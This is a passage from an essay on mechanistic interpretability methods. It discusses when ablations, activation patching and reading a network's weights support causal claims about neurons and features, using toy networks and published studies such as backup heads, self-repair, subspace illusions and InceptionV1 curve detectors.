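y = 3·v + max(0, u − 10)

On real images, unit u is never above 2, so the extra term is always zero and u still has no effect. Setting u to 20 raises the output by 10, which shows that u can change the output, but not that it does so on real images.

An artificial effect can still be useful to someone who only wants to control a model, but it may not explain what the unit normally does. This makes it hard to interpret Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature, which made a model repeat "school" when amplified very strongly.

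### Other components that compensate

An ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is. Suppose a unit adds 4 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher sets it to zero, a later component reacts to the change and adds 3 more than usual:

measured drop = 4 − 3 = 1

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) found attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the researchers disable the heads that normally perform the task. They called these backup heads.

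In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect between whole layers. They removed attention layers one at a time from a language model as it recalled facts, and compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit with the drop in the logit after its removal. The drop was often smaller than the contribution, because a later attention layer made up part of the difference. The model developed these backups even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious cause.

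Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that models of several families also compensate for the loss of single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Some of it came from the normalisation step just before the output. This step rescales the total, so removing one head's contribution can make the others larger even though no other component has taken over that head's function.

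When later components compensate for a deleted unit, the small drop correctly measures the effect of deleting it but can understate what the unit contributes in normal operation. To measure that contribution, researchers can hold the later components at their original values while they remove the unit, or remove the suspected backups as well.

Removing a unit and its backup together should do more damage than removing each alone does in total. Yavuz did not find this in the second study, where subsets of neurons had about 80% of the effect expected from their individual effects. But the selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it may have missed backups, which have little effect until the unit they replace is gone.

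Even without compensation, testing one neuron at a time can miss contributions spread over many neurons, as with the swaps in GPT-2 XL. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

### Directions that open a dormant path

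Many objects of study, including SAE features, are directions that span several neurons. Patching a direction can change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

To see how, add a unit d to the original toy network. It is 0 on every image, but it would strongly affect the output if it were ever active:

y = 0·u + 3·v + 6·d

On an image with a dog's eye, u and v are 2 and the output is 6. On an image without one, everything is 0. Swapping u between the two images changes nothing, and neither does swapping d, which is 0 on both.

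Now take the direction that runs equally through u and d. Patching it from the image without an eye into the image with one has to lower u + d from 2 to 0 while leaving u − d at 2. The result is u = 1 and d = −1, so the output is

0·1 + 3·2 + 6·(−1) = 0,

exactly the output for an image without an eye. The reverse patch raises the output from 0 to 6. The direction passes the interchange test perfectly, although v does all the work on real images. Unit u supplies information that the network ignores, and the intervention passes it to the output through d.

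Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and found examples in real models. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They searched one layer for a direction that changed which name the model predicted, then split it into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that the output weights map to zero. If the direction worked as it appeared to, dropping the second part should have made no difference, but it greatly weakened the effect. They also gave an example of a direction that passed closer inspection, and they did not reject the method in general.

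Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject good explanations. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated the directions.

The reply makes it harder to treat an ignored part as proof that a direction is wrong. If a network spreads a concept over several units and later layers use only some of them, even a reasonable direction for the concept may have a part that those layers ignore. But a successful swap still isn't sufficient evidence that the direction is right. In the toy network, a researcher could find out whether it is by patching u and d separately and checking whether d is ever active on real images.

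### Controls for a claim about a unit

Comparison units should resemble the chosen ones in everything except the property of interest. Yavuz compared the chosen neurons with random neurons from the same layers. Because zeroing a large value is a bigger change than zeroing a small one, the first study also tested neurons with high activations but low estimated effects. But Yavuz used only one random group for each question. Testing a hundred would show how often random neurons produce an equally large effect.

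Replacement values should come from an input that differs only in the content the explanation names, and the explanation should predict the new answer. In the second study, the values from other chains came from combined questions, while the matching values came from a first-step question. A closer control would patch the Lion King neurons with values from "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" If the neurons carry the bridge, the model's answer should move towards "France" and not just away from "Scar".

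Testing an intervention at several strengths helps distinguish a unit's normal role from the effects of an extreme value. The range should include the unit's strong natural activations. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a model increased its loss by only 2.9%, so ablating a neuron on inputs where it is barely active may reveal very little about it.

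Researchers also need to check what else the unit changes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in response to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone who tested only the first question might conclude that the neuron carries knowledge of the Bible.

Finally, researchers should test a unit on prompts they didn't use to select it, and use the explanation to predict in advance which of those prompts will still show the effect. If a group of neurons is specific to *The Lion King*, its effect should persist when the riddle is rephrased but not when the subject changes to the Eiffel Tower. If the group carries the bridge in any two-step question, the effect should persist in both cases. The effects of Yavuz's groups persisted on rephrased questions but mostly disappeared on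 other chains, which fits the narrower description.

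## Whether causal knowledge of a unit can be had without intervening

"Causal understanding of a unit requires intervention" can mean three different things:

- A causal claim about a unit, such as "this unit makes the answer 'dog' more likely", is a claim about what would happen if something changed the unit.
- Someone has to change the unit to find out whether the claim is true.
- A person who understands the unit can predict what will happen when someone changes it.

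A student who reads that ablating a certain neuron changes a model's answer learns a causal fact about the neuron without intervening, though the student may be unable to predict the result of any other ablation. Most of the disagreement is about whether someone has to intervene to discover such facts.

### The ladder of causation

Joshi and colleagues argue that the evidence for a claim has to match the claim's strength, which they judge by Pearl's "ladder of causation". The bottom rung is association. In the refusal example, if a layer's activations predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. The middle rung is intervention. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the activations affect refusal on average, for the prompts and measure used in the test. The top rung is counterfactuals about single cases, such as whether the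 model would have refused a particular prompt if its activations had been different.

An average effect can hide effects on individual cases. Suppose that patching a unit makes a model refuse 20 prompts it used to answer, and answer 20 it used to refuse. The refusal rate stays the same, even though patching the unit changed the outcome for 40 prompts.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The comparison relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use without causal meaning, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of mistaken findings.

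### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that evidence from a lower rung is generally not enough. One of their examples is a drug that seems to help patients but harms them on average:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who happened to be treated this way | 74% | 32% |
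| Survival if everyone were treated this way | 25% | 40% |

A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug helps them and kills everyone else, but doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. Most of the people who take it would therefore have done well without it.

The theorem is about structural causal models, which consist of variables, a function that calculates each variable from other variables and unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. A complete model determines the answer to every question on all three rungs. According to the theorem, for almost any model there is another that implies the same answers on a lower rung but different answers on a higher one. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Bareinboim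 and colleagues assume that the variables are finite and that no variable affects itself through a loop.

The known exceptions are between the top two rungs, interventions and counterfactuals. For example, if Y copies X, observations and experiments together are enough to answer every counterfactual question. There are no exceptions between the bottom two rungs, so observations alone are never enough to answer every question about interventions.

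The toy network with units u and v computes y = 0·u + 3·v. A second network could compute y = 3·u + 0·v. Since u and v are equal on all 100 images, both networks produce the same activations and outputs, so recordings on these images cannot distinguish them. Setting u to zero on an image with a dog's eye does distinguish them, because the output stays at 6 in the first network and falls to 0 in the second.

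But anyone who looks at the weights can tell them apart. The theorem limits what someone can learn from data alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that a person who knows the mechanisms can calculate any causal effect from them. They also caution that the theorem does not prove causal inference from observations impossible, because observations combined with assumptions about the causal structure are often enough.

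Networks are also unusual on the top rung, because a researcher can run one again on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change one unit. In the drug example, about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have survived with the drug, but no experiment could confirm this, because nobody can bring them back and treat them. Joshi and colleagues accept what a rerun shows about a single run of the network, but still consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable in practice. Their doubts seem strongest for claims that extend to other prompts or depend on what else the researcher holds fixed.

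### Woodward's account

The philosopher James Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions without requiring anyone to carry them out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, X causes Y on this kind of account if Y would change under a suitable intervention on X. Woodward's conditions for a suitable intervention are that it

- determines the value of X by itself, overriding X's usual causes;
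- does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
- does not result from something that affects Y by such a route;
- leaves Y's other causes unchanged, except those that lie between X and Y.

Overwriting a unit's activation in code meets all four conditions. Covering a dog's eye with a grey patch may not, because the edges of the patch could affect the unit even if the eye doesn't. The encyclopedia's example of this problem is the placebo effect, in which giving patients a drug helps them although the drug itself does nothing.

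The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can change its pull to check. There may not even be a physically possible way to do so without affecting the tides in other ways, since a body massive enough to move the moon would probably disturb them too. Woodward argues that the causal claim is still supported, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen to the tides if only the moon's pull changed.

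On this account, a causal claim about a unit has to be about interventions, but researchers may establish it without intervening. The weights and code of a neural network specify its computation exactly, so researchers don't have to rely on experiments on other objects, as people partly do when they trust Newtonian theory.

### Deriving an effect from the weights

In practice, deriving a unit's effect from the weights is harder than in the toy network. Suppose unit u feeds a later unit whose activation is never negative, and this later unit determines the output:

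y = max(0, u + b(x))

Here b(x) is everything else that the later unit receives on input x. If b(x) is 1, changing u from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 1. If b(x) is −3, the same change leaves the output at 0. The weight on u is 1 in both cases, so to predict the effect a researcher also needs to know b(x), which usually means running the network on x.

Deriving the exact effect of a unit u for a given input requires recalculating everything that depends on u, which is the same calculation an ablation performs. For someone with the code, deriving the effect exactly is therefore much the same as intervening on the unit. Physical systems are different, since the moon's effect on the tides can be calculated without moving the moon.

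People who read weights usually simplify the full calculation by leaving parts of it out. Vocabulary projection skips the layers between a feature and the output. Another common simplification is to ignore small weights. Suppose a unit has 10 incoming weights of 0.5 and 1,000 of magnitude 0.02, and all the units feeding it have an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 5. If the small weights are positive and negative at random, their total is typically around 0.02 · √1000 ≈ 0.6, and ignoring them does little harm. If they are all positive, they contribute 20, and ignoring them leaves out most of the unit's input.

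Compensation by later components causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, a unit added 4 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowered the logit by only 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes direct causes, whose effect remains when everything else is held fixed, from total causes, whose effect includes every route. We can read the direct effect of 4 from the weight between the unit and the output, but finding the total effect of 1 also requires working out how later components react. To check whether a shortcut has left out something important, we compare its prediction with the full calculation, which means testing the shortcut by intervention.

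### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

One of the most detailed attempts to understand units through their weights concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights, and curve detectors were one of their main examples. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then studied these neurons closely in *Curve Detectors*. Curves made a good test case because they are easy to generate artificially and only slightly more complex than edges, which image networks are widely agreed to detect in their first layer.

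The photographs that activate each neuron most strongly and the neuron's feature visualizations both show curves at a particular orientation. The neurons also respond as expected to artificial curves with different radii and orientations. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. Rotating an image intervenes on the input, so the evidence that orientation matters did not come only from unedited photographs.

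After naming the neurons in the earlier layers, they plotted the weights from each one to a curve detector, position by position. A curve detector gets positive input from neurons that detect lines and simpler curves running along its preferred arc, and negative input from neurons that detect conflicting orientations. This explains why a curve at the right orientation activates the detector. But the weights alone show only that one neuron excites another, so the explanation depends on the names of the earlier neurons, which came partly from what those neurons respond to.

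*Curve Circuits* (2021), a sequel, describes how the researchers tested this explanation by building their own curve detectors. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, following the algorithm they thought they had found instead of copying the trained weights. The handwritten detectors had approximately the same activations as the learned ones when shown artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations.

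If the researchers had badly misread the weights, their neurons would probably have responded most strongly to the wrong curves. The match is therefore good evidence about what drives the learned neurons, and the researchers obtained it without changing anything inside InceptionV1.

The comparison was necessary because the explanation was incomplete. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves. Testing on artificial curves can't rule this out, because a learned neuron that also responded to a certain fur texture could still match its handwritten counterpart on every curve.

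The match also doesn't show how the curve detectors affect the output. Olah and colleagues found that later neurons for shapes such as circles use the curve detectors as one would expect, but this finding covers only the next step or so in the network. A researcher could measure the effect on InceptionV1's classifications by deleting the curve detectors or replacing them with the handwritten ones.

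*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve-detecting features, found with sparse autoencoders, that fill gaps between the ten known neurons. Even a perfect description of those neurons would therefore not fully explain how the network detects curves. Someone who assumed that the ten neurons carried all the information about curves might also overestimate the damage from deleting them.

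### Treating every input as an experiment

Another argument against the need for special interventions is that running a network is already an experiment. The researcher chooses an image, feeds it in and measures the unit, and nothing can affect the unit except through the image. For whole images, this is correct:

P(activation | image = i) = P(activation | do(image = i))

A description such as "responds to dog eyes" is about one feature of an image, but unedited photographs rarely show a dog's eyes without its face.

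A simulation in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) shows how much depends on the choice of images. The simulation had 100 neurons. A horizontal bar usually made half of them produce a pulse, and a vertical bar usually made the same half fire in a rhythm. There were 10,000 images, a quarter each with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The paper's algorithm grouped the images by the responses they produced and correctly recovered the four groups.

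Suppose instead that the dataset contained only images with both bars or neither. The pulse and the rhythm would still depend on the image, but no algorithm could tell which bar caused which response. Chalupka and colleagues point out that they could design the original, well-balanced dataset only because they already knew the answer. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in text. If sentiment and topic always change together, a method that learns from those changes can't separate them.

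A researcher can learn what drives a unit from unedited inputs if the candidate features sometimes occur separately and the researcher finds enough of those cases. Eyes and faces occur separately in only two of the toy dataset's 100 images. Without such images, the researcher would have to edit an image or study the weights.

Running more inputs is even less informative about the unit's effect on the output, because each new image changes many units at once.

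### Neurons as mediators

Neuroscientists face a more severe form of this problem. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that when neuroscientists say a neuron "represents" or "encodes" a stimulus, they usually also mean that it is a mediator, helping to turn the stimulus into behaviour. Typical experiments only record activity, so they can't establish that role.

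If a stimulus s affected behaviour b only through the recorded activity r, a simple formula would give the effect of r on b:

effect = Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

The formula fails when there are other routes. In the toy network, let s be 1 when a dog's eye is visible and 0 otherwise. Then u = v = 2s and y = 6s, so the estimated effect is 6/2 = 3 for both units. This is right for v, but the true effect of u is 0, so the formula wrongly attributes v's effect to u.

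Neuroscientists record only a tiny share of the neurons in a brain, so they can't rule out such a route. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but that would not be enough in this example because u and v never differ. If u and v sometimes differed, someone who knew that y was a weighted sum of them could work out the weights 0 and 3 from recordings alone. Intervention is therefore not always necessary, but doing without it requires both suitable data and knowledge of the network's structure.

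Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable: the neurons' activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, inactivating them abolishes the behaviour, activating them produces it, and no parallel pathway shows the same activity. They say that experiments providing all four are rare and usually not feasible in mammals. In artificial networks, activating and inactivating units is easy. But unit v would fail the requirement about parallel pathways because u has the same activity, even though v mediates between the eye and the output.

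Even an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, a distinction Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover. The immediate disruption partly reflects how the rest of the brain reacts to the sudden loss, so it doesn't reveal what the region normally contributes.

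Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. On this view, a person who understands the component should be able to predict the results of several different interventions, so one successful ablation is not enough to show understanding.

### Correct predictions from heuristics

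Someone might still predict the effects of interventions correctly without understanding the unit. In the occlusion experiment, a rule about the main object in the photograph predicted about as well as people who had seen an explanation. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that accurate prediction does not by itself establish that a mechanism exists.

Suppose a network has 100 units that all rise and fall with the output. Ninety, like v, affect the output, and ten, like u, do not. A participant who assumes that deleting any of them will lower the output is right 90% of the time, without knowing anything about how the units differ. If the test contained equal numbers of both kinds, the same participant would score 50%.

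The problem lies more in the choice of test cases than in prediction as a standard. If a rule correctly predicted the effects of every intervention on a unit, including new kinds of intervention on new inputs, it would be hard to say what causal knowledge was missing. Ordinary heuristics fail on particular cases, and a good test includes those cases. For this network, it would report the score for the ten inactive units separately. A participant who assumes that every unit matters would get all ten wrong, while someone who had read the output weights would get them all right without deleting any units.
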